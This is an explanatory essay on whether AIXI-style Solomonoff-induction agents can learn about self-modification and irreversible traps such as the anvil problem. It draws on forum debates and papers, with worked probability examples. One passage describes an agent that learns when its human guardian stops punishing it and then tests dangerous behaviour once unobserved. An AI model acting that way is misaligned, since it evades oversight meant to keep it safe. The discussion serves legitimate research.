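# Can Solomonoff induction learn about self-modification when mistakes cannot be undone?

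## The question and the concepts behind it

The anvil problem is a thought experiment about a learning agent and the computer that runs it. The agent controls a robot arm that can reach both an anvil and the computer. It has never been damaged, so it has no evidence of how smashing the computer would affect its later observations and rewards. A person would immediately see that the agent shouldn't drop the anvil on the computer, because people already know a good deal about brains, bodies and heavy objects. An agent that starts with no knowledge has to learn this from experience, but the only direct experience of it would destroy the agent before it could learn anything.

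The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He devised it as an objection to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter set out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It then picks the actions from which it expects the most reward. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, but theorists use AIXI as a standard of comparison for agents that could be built, so it matters whether AIXI would destroy itself.

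Yudkowsky argued that AIXI cannot represent the possibility of an outside event changing its own computations. In 2014, a commenter using the name V_V on the online forum LessWrong disagreed, arguing that AIXI does weigh hypotheses in which an action alters or disables the agent. In V_V's view, the difficulty is that those hypotheses might not gain enough probability before the agent makes a mistake it cannot undo.

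### How AIXI predicts and chooses

In the model, an agent and an environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward $r_k$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats both the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries the actions and another carries the percepts, so an environment is a program that takes in the actions so far and returns the next observation and reward. Each machine also has its own work tape, which the other can neither read nor write. The model therefore leaves out events in which the environment changes the agent's memory, such as an anvil falling on it.

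If the agent knew which program it faced, it could work out the best actions by calculation alone. It does not know, so AIXI averages over all the candidates:

$$\xi(e_1 \ldots e_m \mid a_1 \ldots a_m) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\; \nu(e_1 \ldots e_m \mid a_1 \ldots a_m)$$

Here $\nu$ runs over all computable environments, including those that behave randomly. The term $\nu(e_1 \ldots e_m \mid a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. For an environment without randomness, it is 1 or 0. $K(\nu)$ is the description length of $\nu$, the number of bits in the shortest program for it on a chosen universal machine (one that can run any program). The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ make up the Solomonoff prior. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than another starts with about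 a thousandth of the other's weight. The sum $\xi$ is the Solomonoff mixture.

Learning requires no additional mechanism, because an environment program that predicts a wrong percept permanently drops out of the sum, leaving only the programs that still fit the history.

AIXI puts this mixture into a rule for choosing actions, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compresses into one line. In the notation used above it reads:

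$$a_k \;=\; \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \; (r_k + \cdots + r_m)\; \xi(e_1 \ldots e_m \mid a_1 \ldots a_m)$$

The number $m$ is the horizon, the last cycle whose reward counts. The actions and percepts before cycle $k$ stay fixed at what really happened. It is easiest to read the rule from the right. Take a possible future, add up its rewards from now to the horizon, and multiply by the weight that the mixture gives to that future. Each summation sign adds over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each "max" picks the best action in response to what has arrived by then. The outermost "arg max" returns the action for the present cycle with the highest total. (Strictly, an expected reward would also require dividing by the probability of the history, but that number is the same for every action and cannot change which one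 wins.)

The rule uses a maximising action for every later cycle up to $m$. It has no separate term for the possibility that something other than this rule will later produce the agent's outputs. Much of the dispute over AIXI and self-modification comes from this feature.

Because AIXI is uncomputable, Hutter also constructed AIXItl, a computable variant limited to programs of length $l$ and running time $t$ per cycle. It searches for programs whose estimates of their own expected reward are provably never too high, and in each cycle it follows the one with the highest estimate. Its computation time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$. When $l$ is 1,000 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$, so AIXItl is far too slow to run in practice. It is still useful here because we can at least imagine it as a physical machine with an anvil hanging over it.

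### Traps and self-modification

A toy environment with three states is enough to define the remaining terms. The agent earns a reward of 1 per cycle in the workshop and 0 in the corridor, and it can stay where it is or walk between the two. In the workshop it can also drop the anvil on its computer, which leads to a third state, the wreck. There it earns 0 and can no longer act, whatever the formula would have output next.

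Without the anvil, the agent can get from the workshop to the corridor and back, so every state remains reachable from every other. An environment with this property is called ergodic. Papers differ on the exact definition, but the common idea is that no mistake is permanent. If the agent does not know the layout and wastes its first 50 cycles in the corridor, its average reward over 1,000 cycles is 0.95, against a best possible 1. Over a million cycles it is 0.99995. The average loss from not knowing the layout approaches zero, so a learner can try everything and still come close to the best possible average in the long run.

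With the anvil back in the example, an agent that drops it in cycle 10, after nine cycles of reward, averages 0.009 over 1,000 cycles and practically zero over a million. The comparison only gets worse with more time. The wreck is a trap, meaning a state or set of states from which the agent can no longer reach the better ones.

Self-modification means any change to the agent's own program, memory or hardware that its actions cause, including damage and destruction. Dropping the anvil and soldering in more memory both count. Self-modification need not be a trap. Suppose that instead of the wreck there is an upgrade, a state in which a better program controls the arm and earns 2 per cycle forever. There is still no way back to the workshop, so the environment is still not ergodic, but the upgrade doesn't rule out any better outcome.

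An environment that allows self-modification usually contains traps, because a bad self-modification can damage the agent's means of recovery. After an ordinary mistake, such as walking into the corridor, the agent can notice the missing reward and walk out again. But if it cuts the wire to its arm, no later decision has any effect. If it corrupts its program, the corrupted program makes the later decisions and may never look for a way back. If it wipes its memory, it may have no record that anything better existed. Careless changes are also likely to be bad, since most random edits to a working program break it. There are exceptions. A technician who repairs the machine every evening, or a backup that reloads the original program from a place the agent cannot touch, would make the damage temporary.

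The example also shows why learning does not easily solve the problem. An agent that has only walked between the workshop and the corridor has the same history whether the untried action leads to the wreck or to the upgrade. Trying the action would reveal which, but if it leads to the wreck, the agent would find out too late to avoid it.

### V_V's argument

V_V was replying to a series of posts in which MIRI researchers treated Hutter's AIXI model as an agent that stands outside its world. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, used the word "Cartesian", after Descartes's division of mind from matter, for an agent that cannot redescribe its own thinking in physical terms. His follow-up, *The Problem with AIXI*, applied this criticism to AIXI. Only action bits and sensory bits cross the boundary between AIXI and its environment, and the AIXI equation always derives future actions from an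 intact memory and decision rule. Bensinger argued that AIXI could therefore learn every detail of its hardware and still fail to predict that damage to the hardware would change its decisions. In a third post, Nate Soares gave an example in which AIXItl runs inside a simulated robot and loses a game that only a robot able to rewrite its own code can win.

In a comment under Bensinger's first post, V_V thought that this conflated two problems. One is learning by trial and error in an unknown environment where mistakes are permanent, and the other is making decisions in an environment where actions may modify the agent. The anvil belongs to the first, since any trial-and-error learner with an inaccurate model can walk off a cliff, whether or not its model includes the agent. V_V noted that researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) knew this problem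 well, and that the early AIXI papers avoided it by assuming ergodicity. V_V doubted that it has a general solution, because the agent needs either a prior that suits its particular environment or supervision. Reasoning about oneself seemed easier to V_V, who wrote in the same thread that an ordinary agent can understand "destroys me" as a state of the world in which its ability to gain reward is permanently compromised.

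The full argument came later in 2014, in the discussion of Soares's post, and it has four steps.

AIXI's hypotheses cover all computable environments, including some in which the agent's actions have no effect after a certain moment and another part of the world drives whatever those actions used to drive. V_V called that other part the "successor". As a program, a successor hypothesis is an ordinary description of the world plus an instruction that, from some event onwards, the arm takes its commands from a different process. That process does nothing in the case of the wreck and does better than the agent in the case of the upgrade. The original agent still exists in the model, but it can influence the later world only by shaping the successor before the disconnection. Others in the thread objected that the successor, being computable, can never be AIXI itself. V_V had conceded under Bensinger's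 post that AIXI, being uncomputable, cannot model its own modification, and had hoped that computable relatives of AIXI could. That concession is consistent with the successor hypothesis, which requires only a world that stops responding to AIXI, not a copy of AIXI.

If the hypotheses are there, the remaining question is whether induction can give them what V_V calls "sufficient probability mass". V_V did not say how much is sufficient, but we can calculate it for the toy environment. Suppose the agent is in the workshop with $n$ cycles left, and only the wreck and upgrade hypotheses fit its history. Staying put earns $n$. If the upgrade has probability $p$, the untried action has an expected reward of $2pn$, so AIXI leaves the anvil alone only when $p$ is below one half. If the upgrade were worth 100 per cycle instead of 2, the wreck would need a probability above 99 per cent to deter it.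 The probability sufficient to change the agent's action therefore depends on the rewards that the rival hypotheses predict.

V_V then explains why one cannot take this probability for granted. Scenarios that permit self-modification are usually non-ergodic, while AIXI, like most reinforcement learning methods, has been proven optimal only under an assumption of ergodicity. Hutter's formula assumes only that the environment is computable, so it still returns an action in the workshop, but V_V claims that the proofs do not guarantee that the action is a good one. The theorems have more exact conditions than the word "ergodicity" conveys.

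V_V ended by suggesting two ways around the difficulty, which were to give the agent self-preservation instincts from the start or to give it a guardian that keeps it from harming itself until it has learned enough. These are more concrete versions of the environment-specific prior and the supervision in the earlier comment. V_V saw no reason in principle why an "AIXI-like agent" with one or both of these safeguards could not reason about self-modification. This claim covers only what agents like AIXI could do in principle, and in the same thread V_V called the underlying problem hard and said it had no simple solution.

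V_V had said in that thread that successor hypotheses would gain weight because they accurately predict what the agent observes after a self-modification. Alex Mennen, another participant, replied that the agent must decide before the modification, when it has no such observations. The evidence would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from small, reversible changes to the agent or from what happens to other machines. Mennen added that no agent performs optimally in every non-ergodic environment, so AIXI is no worse off than its competitors. V_V concluded that they did not really disagree.

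### Three questions for the evidence

Whether V_V was right depends on three questions that call for different kinds of evidence. The first is whether AIXI can express the hypothesis that an action will change or disconnect it, which one can settle by analysing AIXI's formulas. Work on this question has continued since the forum thread. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to treat rigorously the failures that critics commonly attribute to AIXI as an agent inside its world.

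Whether the hypothesis gets enough weight in time depends on description lengths and on the evidence an agent can collect safely. Theorems about learners in environments with traps are also relevant. Unlike a predictor that only observes, an agent influences which data it gets by acting on its beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that acting on a universal prior does not produce enough exploration, and that AIXI keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely. An agent whose prior wrongly favours dropping an anvil on itself may get no correction before the anvil falls, and one whose prior wrongly treats a harmless upgrade as dangerous may never try it and so never be corrected.

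For these remedies to work, an instinct has to cover dangers that the designer did not list, without scaring the agent away from changes that would help it, and a guardian has to leave the agent able to look after itself once the supervision ends. Bensinger had already raised a difficulty with a simple version of the guardian, a person who lowers the reward whenever the agent moves towards a cliff or starts to lift the anvil. The agent learns to predict when the person will lower the reward. It may then correctly infer that the punishments will stop when the person leaves the room, and test this by going to the edge of the cliff.

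## Arguments about whether AIXI can represent a change to itself

Yudkowsky and V_V disagreed about what AIXI's hypotheses contain. The most direct way to settle this is to write down a hypothesis in which the agent's body or program changes and check whether it is one of the computable environments AIXI already considers.

### An altered actuator

One of several AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts gave the simplest example. A robot has one command that stretches out its left arm and another that stretches out its right. In the altered world everything stays the same until cycle 718, and from then on the "left" command moves the right arm. If $\nu$ is the original environment, the altered one is

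$$\nu'(e_1 \ldots e_m \mid a_1 \ldots a_m) \;=\; \nu(e_1 \ldots e_m \mid f_1(a_1) \ldots f_m(a_m))$$

The function $f_k$ leaves every command unchanged through cycle 718 and then changes "left" to "right". A program for $\nu'$ applies $f_k$ to each action and then runs the program for $\nu$, so $\nu'$ is computable whenever $\nu$ is. If $\nu'$ is the true world, AIXI's history will record a "left" command in cycle 719 and a camera image of the right arm moving. The programs that predicted the left arm would move then drop out of the mixture, while $\nu'$ remains.

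A switch at a fixed cycle is not self-modification, because the agent did not cause it. But the program can instead make the switch when the robot swaps the two cables that lead to its arms. The same construction covers changes to the senses, using a function that alters percepts before they reach the agent. The specialist added that no program can describe an alteration that follows no computable rule, but no computable agent could learn it either.

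### A successor that takes over

V_V's successor hypothesis is an extreme case of the altered actuator, in which the function ignores the agent's command. After the triggering event, the arm receives the output of $\sigma$, any computable rule that turns the state of the world into a command. The hypothesis is still a program, so it is in AIXI's mixture.

Under a successor hypothesis, all actions after the event lead to the same rewards, so the "max" in the AIXI formula for each later cycle makes no difference, although it seems to imply that the agent goes on choosing. AIXI therefore credits the triggering action with the rewards $\sigma$ will earn.

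Suppose that the agent in the workshop has 100 cycles left and earns 1 per cycle by working. It can also spend one cycle cutting a cable on its own computer and selling the copper, which earns 5. If the cable is a spare, cutting it earns 5 plus 99 cycles of work, or 104. If the cable carries the agent's commands to the arm, cutting it earns 5 and then nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the cable carries the commands, the expected reward is $104 - 99p$ for cutting it and 100 for leaving it alone, so AIXI leaves it alone once $p$ is above about 4 per cent. AIXI's plan still lists actions for the later cycles, chosen for the case where the cable is a spare, but they don't affect the reward in the other case. A hypothesis in which the agent loses control can therefore change what AIXI does now, if that hypothesis has enough weight beforehand.

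Bensinger also objected that a smashed computer receives no more percepts, while AIXI always expects another one. The specialist saw no real difference between an end to the percepts and an endless run of black images with a fixed reward, which is easy to program. The formal definition of AIXI also allows percepts to end, because it includes environments whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than one. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent or its world ceases to exist. They also point out that one definition of value counts the rewards from before the death, while under another a future that contains a death contributes nothing.

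### Whether the successor can be AIXI

AIXI's formula has no term for the world changing how AIXI chooses, so Mennen inferred that AIXI considers no world in which the barrier between agent and environment fails. V_V answered with the successor hypothesis, and Mennen objected that a computable successor cannot be AIXI.

This is true, but how much it matters depends on what the modification leaves behind. A smashed computer does nothing, which is computable behavior. If a technician replaces the agent with other software, that software is a program too. Another participant in the thread pointed out that the objection does apply to modifications that leave an uncomputable agent choosing the actions. For example, if an accident erases the last 50 cycles from AIXI's memory but leaves its decision rule intact, AIXI will choose its later actions from a shorter history, and no program can compute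 those actions exactly.

AIXItl has a similar problem with time. It considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle, but itself needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, so none of those programs can run a full copy of it. V_V suggested giving AIXItl a copy of its own source code so that it could recognise itself inside a world model, but did not develop the idea.

V_V expected a weighted mixture of computable approximations to stand in for AIXI's exact successor. In an exchange with the commenter Cyan, Mennen eventually conceded that AIXI does consider worlds that stop responding to it and start responding to an approximation of it. Mennen still thought it generous to say that AIXI identifies itself with the approximation, and doubted that such hypotheses would ever gain much weight. The specialist thought complete self-understanding was probably impossible for any agent, including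 people. Someone who expects to be forgetful after an operation can plan for it without an exact model of their own brain, and a rough model of the forgetful agent would similarly be enough for AIXI to plan with.

### The boundary that Cyan found

Cyan argued for most of the thread that induction would teach AIXI about its own hardware, but dropped the claim after working through one hypothesis in detail. In the example, AIXI is a circuit board with sensors and actuators, wired to a box that does the Solomonoff induction. The hypothesis is a program that simulates the complete physics of the room, including the board and even the waste heat, with a computable approximation in place of the box. In each cycle, the program takes AIXI's action, sets the voltage on the simulated output wire to match, and runs the physics forward until the next percept reaches the simulated input wire. Then it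 stops and waits for another action.

The next output voltage comes from outside the simulation, so nothing that happens inside the simulated box affects it. If a laser sliced the simulated computer in half, the program would still set the voltage on its output wire. In a similar example from Soares, AIXItl might notice that a memory chip's contents match its own calculations, but it wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting the chip, because it assumes it will go on calculating correctly.

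Cyan's simulation gets this wrong, but other programs also fit the agent's history. One is the same simulation with an added instruction to take the output voltage from whatever remains of the box after any damage. The two programs make the same predictions while the box is intact, but the longer one also predicts what happens when the laser hits. It is a successor hypothesis, with the damaged box as the successor. The extra instruction lowers its weight, but it is still in the mixture.

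A program needs the extra instruction only to predict what happens when the part that chooses actions is damaged. If the anvil lands on the robot's arm, even the shorter program predicts the result, because the arm lies beyond the output wire and the simulated physics covers it. Cyan had made this point earlier in the thread, arguing that AIXI can learn that all its effects on the world pass through an actuator and that breaking the actuator ends them.

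Cyan later reread an introduction to AIXI and became unsure again, wondering whether AIXI runs each simulation from the input wire to the output wire and discards any plan whose next action differs from the simulated machine's. Hutter's formula instead gives the actions to the environment programs as input, so the programs don't predict them. An agent whose hypotheses do predict its actions is different from AIXI and has its own problems.

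### Which part of the world is "me"

Bensinger's version of the worry is that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis, meaning every way the world might be, but not every indexical hypothesis, meaning every way it might be located in that world. It can simulate a scientist who knows she is made of atoms, but in Bensinger's view, none of its hypotheses represents AIXI as the one doing the hypothesising.

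AIXI can express part of its location, because every environment program must specify where percepts come from and where actions go. If two identical robots stand in a room, one program reads the first robot's camera and another reads the second's. AIXI can find out which program is right by moving an arm and looking at the result. But the programs do not represent the calculation that produces the actions as a process inside one of the robots.

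V_V replied with a successor hypothesis in which the successor is a subroutine called AGENT. If AIXI's last effective action drops an anvil on AGENT, the rewards fall, and AIXI can take this into account beforehand. The program has no term for "me", but it predicts the right consequences for the right action, which is all that AIXI's formula uses. Bensinger's position was similar in that he accepted that AIXI's hypotheses include simulated experts who could advise it on how to behave as a physical object, but he objected that those hypotheses have low prior probability.

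### Soares's Precommitment game

Soares's example concerns what an agent can do to itself rather than what it can predict. It is a game set in Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot carries a small computer whose program and data sit in numbered registers. A robot called Rob starts in the left of two cells with cargo worth \$1, and another called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. After five steps, the player's score is the total value of the cargo held by robots in the left cell.

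Omega will drop its \$100 in the third step if Rob is certain to drop its \$1 in the same step. Omega can't simulate Rob, so it inspects the first eight registers of Rob's computer. They must contain, in a prescribed form, a program that waits, issues the command to drop the cargo and waits again. After that, the computer may run any code stored in its other registers. To win, Rob has to move right, load the required program, drop its cargo, pick up the \$100 and go home, which a short fixed program can do.

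Soares then supposes that Rob's computer runs AIXItl, which receives its percepts through the input register and sends its actions through the output register. The game repeats indefinitely and Rob keeps its memory, so AIXItl has time to learn the rules. It still never wins, however large it is and however long it trains. Its actions only put commands into the output register, so they can't change its own code, which is in the registers that Omega inspects. AIXItl therefore can't win even by accident. The same would be true of AIXI if Botworld had a computer that could run it.

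AIXItl does not lose because of ignorance, because the rule "Omega pays any robot whose registers look like this" is computable, and an agent could learn to predict perfectly that Omega will refuse to pay it.

One participant therefore blamed the part of the robot that translates AIXItl's output bits into commands. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs such a translator, but the definition of AIXItl leaves its design open. If the translator had no command for "move right", no agent could win, however intelligent. If it had a command for writing to the registers, AIXItl could in principle load Omega's program. Soares answered that once the agent overwrites its code, the machine need not follow the AIXItl rule, so the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply. There is no guarantee that the new program will even have a model of its environment. Mennen expected such an agent to replace itself with something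 useless very quickly. In Mennen's view, the short fixed program wins because its designer knew the rules of the game, an advantage that no agent starting from scratch has.

Another participant proposed a safer translator. AIXItl runs as a virtual program whose actions are complete new programs for the robot. The machine saves a backup before each new program runs and adds an instruction at the end to reload the backup. The agent writes these programs in a language that guarantees they finish. Omega's rules seem to allow this, because they prescribe only eight registers and let the computer run other code afterwards. AIXItl would then treat a temporary change to the robot's program as an ordinary action with ordinary consequences. The proposer admitted that the agent still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that the environment might tamper with the backup.

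Soares's second game is harder to fix by rewiring. Rob and Omega each earn 2 if they cooperate. Rob can earn 3 by exploiting Omega, but working out how takes so much computation that Rob's computer heats up. Omega can measure the heat and defects if it rises, which leaves both with 1. AIXItl searches through an enormous number of programs in every cycle, so its computer is always hot. It could earn more by calculating less, but none of its actions changes how much it calculates.

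Both games support Soares's conclusion that AIXItl is not the best possible program of its size when its code or heat affects what happens in the world. They do not show that AIXI cannot predict what an anvil would do to it.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter study the simplest agent that treats its own behaviour as part of the world. They call it joint AIXI. Unlike ordinary AIXI, it averages over programs $\nu_i$ that generate the whole history, actions included:

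$$\xi_U(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t) \;=\; \sum_i w_i \, \nu_i(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t)$$

To predict the next percept, it conditions this mixture on the history $h$ and the action $a_t$ under consideration. Each program then has the weight

$$w_i(h\, a_t) \;=\; \frac{w_i \, \nu_i(h\, a_t)}{\xi_U(h\, a_t)}$$

When the agent considers taking $a_t$, programs that gave it a low probability lose weight. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

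This makes a change to the agent much easier to describe. One of the programs generates sensible actions until an anvil falls and only zeros afterwards, so it needs no separate mechanism to disconnect the agent. The planning rule removes some of this benefit, because joint AIXI still picks the best action for every later cycle, as ordinary AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the rule is somewhat short-sighted, and a small example that follows from their definition shows how bad the resulting choices can be.

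Suppose that the mixture assigns 90 per cent probability to a program in which the machine outputs only 0 after the anvil falls and earns nothing. It assigns the other 10 per cent to a program in which the anvil is harmless and the machine outputs 0 or 1 at random, earning 1 whenever it outputs 1. Both programs predict the same percept in the cycle when the anvil falls. When joint AIXI considers outputting 1 in the next cycle, it rules out the first program, which gave that action zero probability, and so expects a reward of 1. Ordinary AIXI, with 90 per cent on a successor hypothesis that predicts that the machine will be wrecked, would expect 0.1.

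Wyeth and Hutter's theorems show a different failure: the joint mixture can fail to learn a very simple environment. There is nothing to observe in this environment, and the reward in each cycle equals the action, 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI's mixture contains a short program for it, so the probability that mixture assigns to the correct rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability of the correct rewards falls towards zero. So no positive constant $c$ makes the joint mixture at least $c$ times as large as the ordinary one for every history. The ordinary mixture's guarantees depend on a bound of this kind.

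They also prove that a correction helps. The probabilities for the next symbol in $\xi_U$ can add up to less than one, because some programs stop. Rescaling them to add up to one makes the predictions correct in the limit for every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the agent does. Whether this also holds for environments with randomness is an open question. Since rescaling removes only the probability that the history will stop, the two results together imply that the uncorrected mixture's error was to keep assigning probability to a stop that never happened, rather than to predict the wrong reward.

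The negative result assumes the worst possible actions. No computable rule generates the action sequence that causes the failure, and joint AIXI may never choose it. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

### Agents with better models of themselves

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, describe Self-AIXI, which keeps one mixture over environments and another over its own policy (a policy is a rule that picks an action for every history). It values an action $a$ after history $h$ by averaging over both:

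$$Q(h, a) \;=\; \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\; Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h, a)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h, a)$ is the expected future reward in environment $\nu$ if the agent takes $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. The current weights are $\omega$ and $w$. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest $Q$, then uses that action to update its beliefs about its own policy.

Self-AIXI thus predicts the later actions in its plan instead of choosing them with a "max". One possible policy $\pi$ acts sensibly until the camera shows a falling anvil and then outputs only zeros. Its useless later actions lower the value of dropping the anvil. Self-AIXI can therefore represent a change in its behaviour, but not the physical cause of that change, because its mixtures over policies and environments are independent. If it watches an anvil crush an identical robot, it learns about the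 environment, but the weights of its own possible policies don't change.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that the class of policies includes Self-AIXI's own, and another is a technical condition that they conjecture holds except in exotic cases. The theorem covers an agent that keeps choosing by its own rule, so it does not cover one that has damaged itself.

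Reflective oracles deal with Mennen's objection. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false. Researchers at MIRI gave both AIXI and its environments access to such an oracle. The resulting agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can contain exact copies of it. A hypothesis can therefore describe exactly how AIXI loses 50 cycles of memory and then continues by its old rule. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach and note that a program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely. They see a serious limitation in the agent still having unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

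Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues combine such oracles with joint prediction. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a whole universe, a program that generates the agent's actions and percepts together. They prove that these hypotheses can include universes containing the agent itself, and that the agent then learns to predict its own universe correctly. The agent's beliefs about itself and the world are no longer independent, because a universe in which two machines share code has a shorter program than one in which they differ. The agent can therefore learn something about its own future behaviour by watching an anvil crush a similar robot.

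The class of universes includes every computable one, including those in which the agent's actions follow a different rule after an accident. The theory does not specify how an agent should plan for this. Meulemans and colleagues explicitly exclude from their requirements the case where the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy, and they list safe self-modification among the open problems. They also find a new risk that an agent of this kind will never depart from a habit, because it would treat doing so as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

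### Which changes AIXI can express

For ordinary AIXI, the answer depends on which part of the agent changes and on what chooses the actions afterwards.

| Change that the agent's action causes | Can AIXI express it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The arm responds differently to commands | Yes | A computable function alters the actions |
| The camera or reward signal works differently | Yes, if the alteration is computable | A computable function alters the percepts |
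| The computer is smashed or disconnected | Yes | The successor does nothing, or the percepts end |
| Another program takes control | Yes | The successor is that program |
| AIXI loses memories but keeps its decision rule | Only approximately | No program computes AIXI; a reflective oracle removes this obstacle |
| The agent rewrites its code or calculates less, with no action for doing so | As a fact about the world, but not as a choice | The wiring gives AIXI no such action |

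The anvil example belongs in the third row. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore too strong for the example he based it on, because AIXI's mixture includes programs in which dropping the anvil ends the agent's influence and its rewards. AIXI still has to weigh those programs against others that predict the anvil will do no harm.

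## Calculating the probability of a self-modification hypothesis

Bayes' rule fixes how much weight AIXI gives at any moment to the programs in which the anvil disables it and to those in which the anvil does no harm. Let $H$ be a hypothesis in which some untried act disables the agent and $S$ one in which the act is harmless, and suppose that they agree about everything else. After actions $a_1 \ldots a_t$ and percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$, their odds are

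$$\frac{w_t(H)}{w_t(S)} \;=\; 2^{-(K(H)-K(S))} \;\times\; \frac{H(e_1 \ldots e_t \mid a_1 \ldots a_t)}{S(e_1 \ldots e_t \mid a_1 \ldots a_t)}$$

Until the agent tries the act, both hypotheses assign the same probability to every percept, so the last fraction is 1. The description lengths determine the initial odds, and these stay the same however many cycles the agent completes without trying the act.

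Mennen had objected to V_V on similar grounds, and another participant in the thread went further, saying that successor hypotheses could help AIXI decide how to modify itself only if they dominated its predictions before it had observed any modification. The participant thought this might be possible but did not say how. The hypotheses don't need to dominate, however, because a minority of the weight can change a decision, as in the example of the copper cable.

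### How many extra bits AIXI can tolerate

Some made-up figures show how large that minority must be. The safe course gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The untried act leads to 0.6 per step if it is harmless and 0 forever if it disables the agent. If $p$ is the probability of harm, the act's expected reward is $0.6(1-p)$ per step, which is below 0.5 only when $p$ is above 1/6. $H$ therefore needs more than a fifth of the weight of $S$. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so $H$ must be less than $\log_2 5$ (about 2.3) bits longer than $S$.

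If $H$ is ten bits longer, its odds are 1 to 1,024. The act then has an expected reward of 0.5994 per step, so AIXI goes ahead. Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary computer text, and a program would probably need more than ten bits to specify that a falling object cuts the computer off from its motors.

The tolerance depends on how much the agent could gain. If the safe course yields a reward of $s$ per step and the act would add $g$, AIXI refrains as long as $H$ is less than $\log_2(s/g)$ bits longer. With $s$ at 0.5, the limit is 5.6 bits for a gain of 0.01 and 9 bits for a gain of 0.001. If the agent expects no gain, any weight on $H$ is enough to stop it.

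However, AIXI's mixture always includes some programs that predict a gain. Bensinger suggests in *The Problem with AIXI* that the agent might suspect there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff and jump to find out. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a program in which the jump brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on is about as long as one in which it brings 0. Their average is 0.5 per step, so the two programs cancel out for an agent that already earns 0.5 per step and favour staying put for one that earns 0.9.

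### Evidence from other machines

The odds between $H$ and $S$ stay fixed, but AIXI also considers many other programs, which make different predictions about events the agent can safely observe. Three more made-up programs show how this works. Program A contains no law about damage, so it predicts that every machine keeps working. Program B is ten bits longer and adds the law that a heavy blow disables any machine. Program C is five bits longer than B and makes an exception for the agent's own computer. Only B predicts that the anvil will disable the agent. At the start, A outweighs B by 1,024 to 1, and AIXI would drop the anvil to earn an extra 0.1 per step.

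Now the agent sees a falling crate smash a machine across the room, and the machine stops working. Program A fits this observation only if it is patched to list the incident as a special case. Suppose each entry in the list adds four bits to the program's length. B and C need no patch, because their law already covers the incident.

| Machines seen smashed | Patched A against B | Chance that the anvil disables the agent | Expected reward per step for dropping it |
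|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.599 |
| 1 | 64 to 1 | 1.5% | 0.591 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 0.481 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | 78% | 0.132 |
| 5 | 1 to 1,024 | 97% | 0.019 |

After seeing two machines smashed, AIXI leaves the anvil alone, although nothing has ever damaged AIXI itself. This is consistent with the fixed odds between B, a general law, and C, the same law with an exception. B outweighs C by 32 to 1 both before the first crate falls and after the fifth. The evidence only removes the programs that treated each breakdown as a coincidence. Those programs had held nearly all the weight, and without them the choice is between B and C.

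### The price of an exception

The result depends on the assumption that the exception requires extra bits. Cyan defended this assumption in the comments under *The Problem with AIXI*. Cyan argued that, as the agent learns how the world works, a program can make an exception for AIXI's own hardware only by treating one chunk of the universe as special, which makes the program longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight already treats that chunk as special, because it is the part of the world that matches AIXI's percepts and actions.

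itaibn0's point lowers the price, since a program that already specifies where the agent's hardware is can refer to it again cheaply. But a low price is enough here. If the exception cost nothing, B and C would have equal weight and the chance of harm would approach one half, still well above 1/6. For AIXI to drop the anvil after seeing many smashed machines, the program with the exception would have to be at least 2.3 bits shorter than the one without.

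That can happen when the damage is inside the part of the agent that chooses its actions. In Cyan's circuit-board example, the shortest simulation exempts the damaged computer, and predicting the damage takes an extra instruction. If that instruction is ten bits long, the agent never assigns harm a probability above 0.1 per cent, however many broken computers it has seen.

An anvil is easier to learn about because it also crushes the output wire, the camera and the power supply, and the simulated physics already covers this damage. AIXI can therefore learn to avoid anvils from evidence about other machines without learning to guard against a corrupted memory chip.

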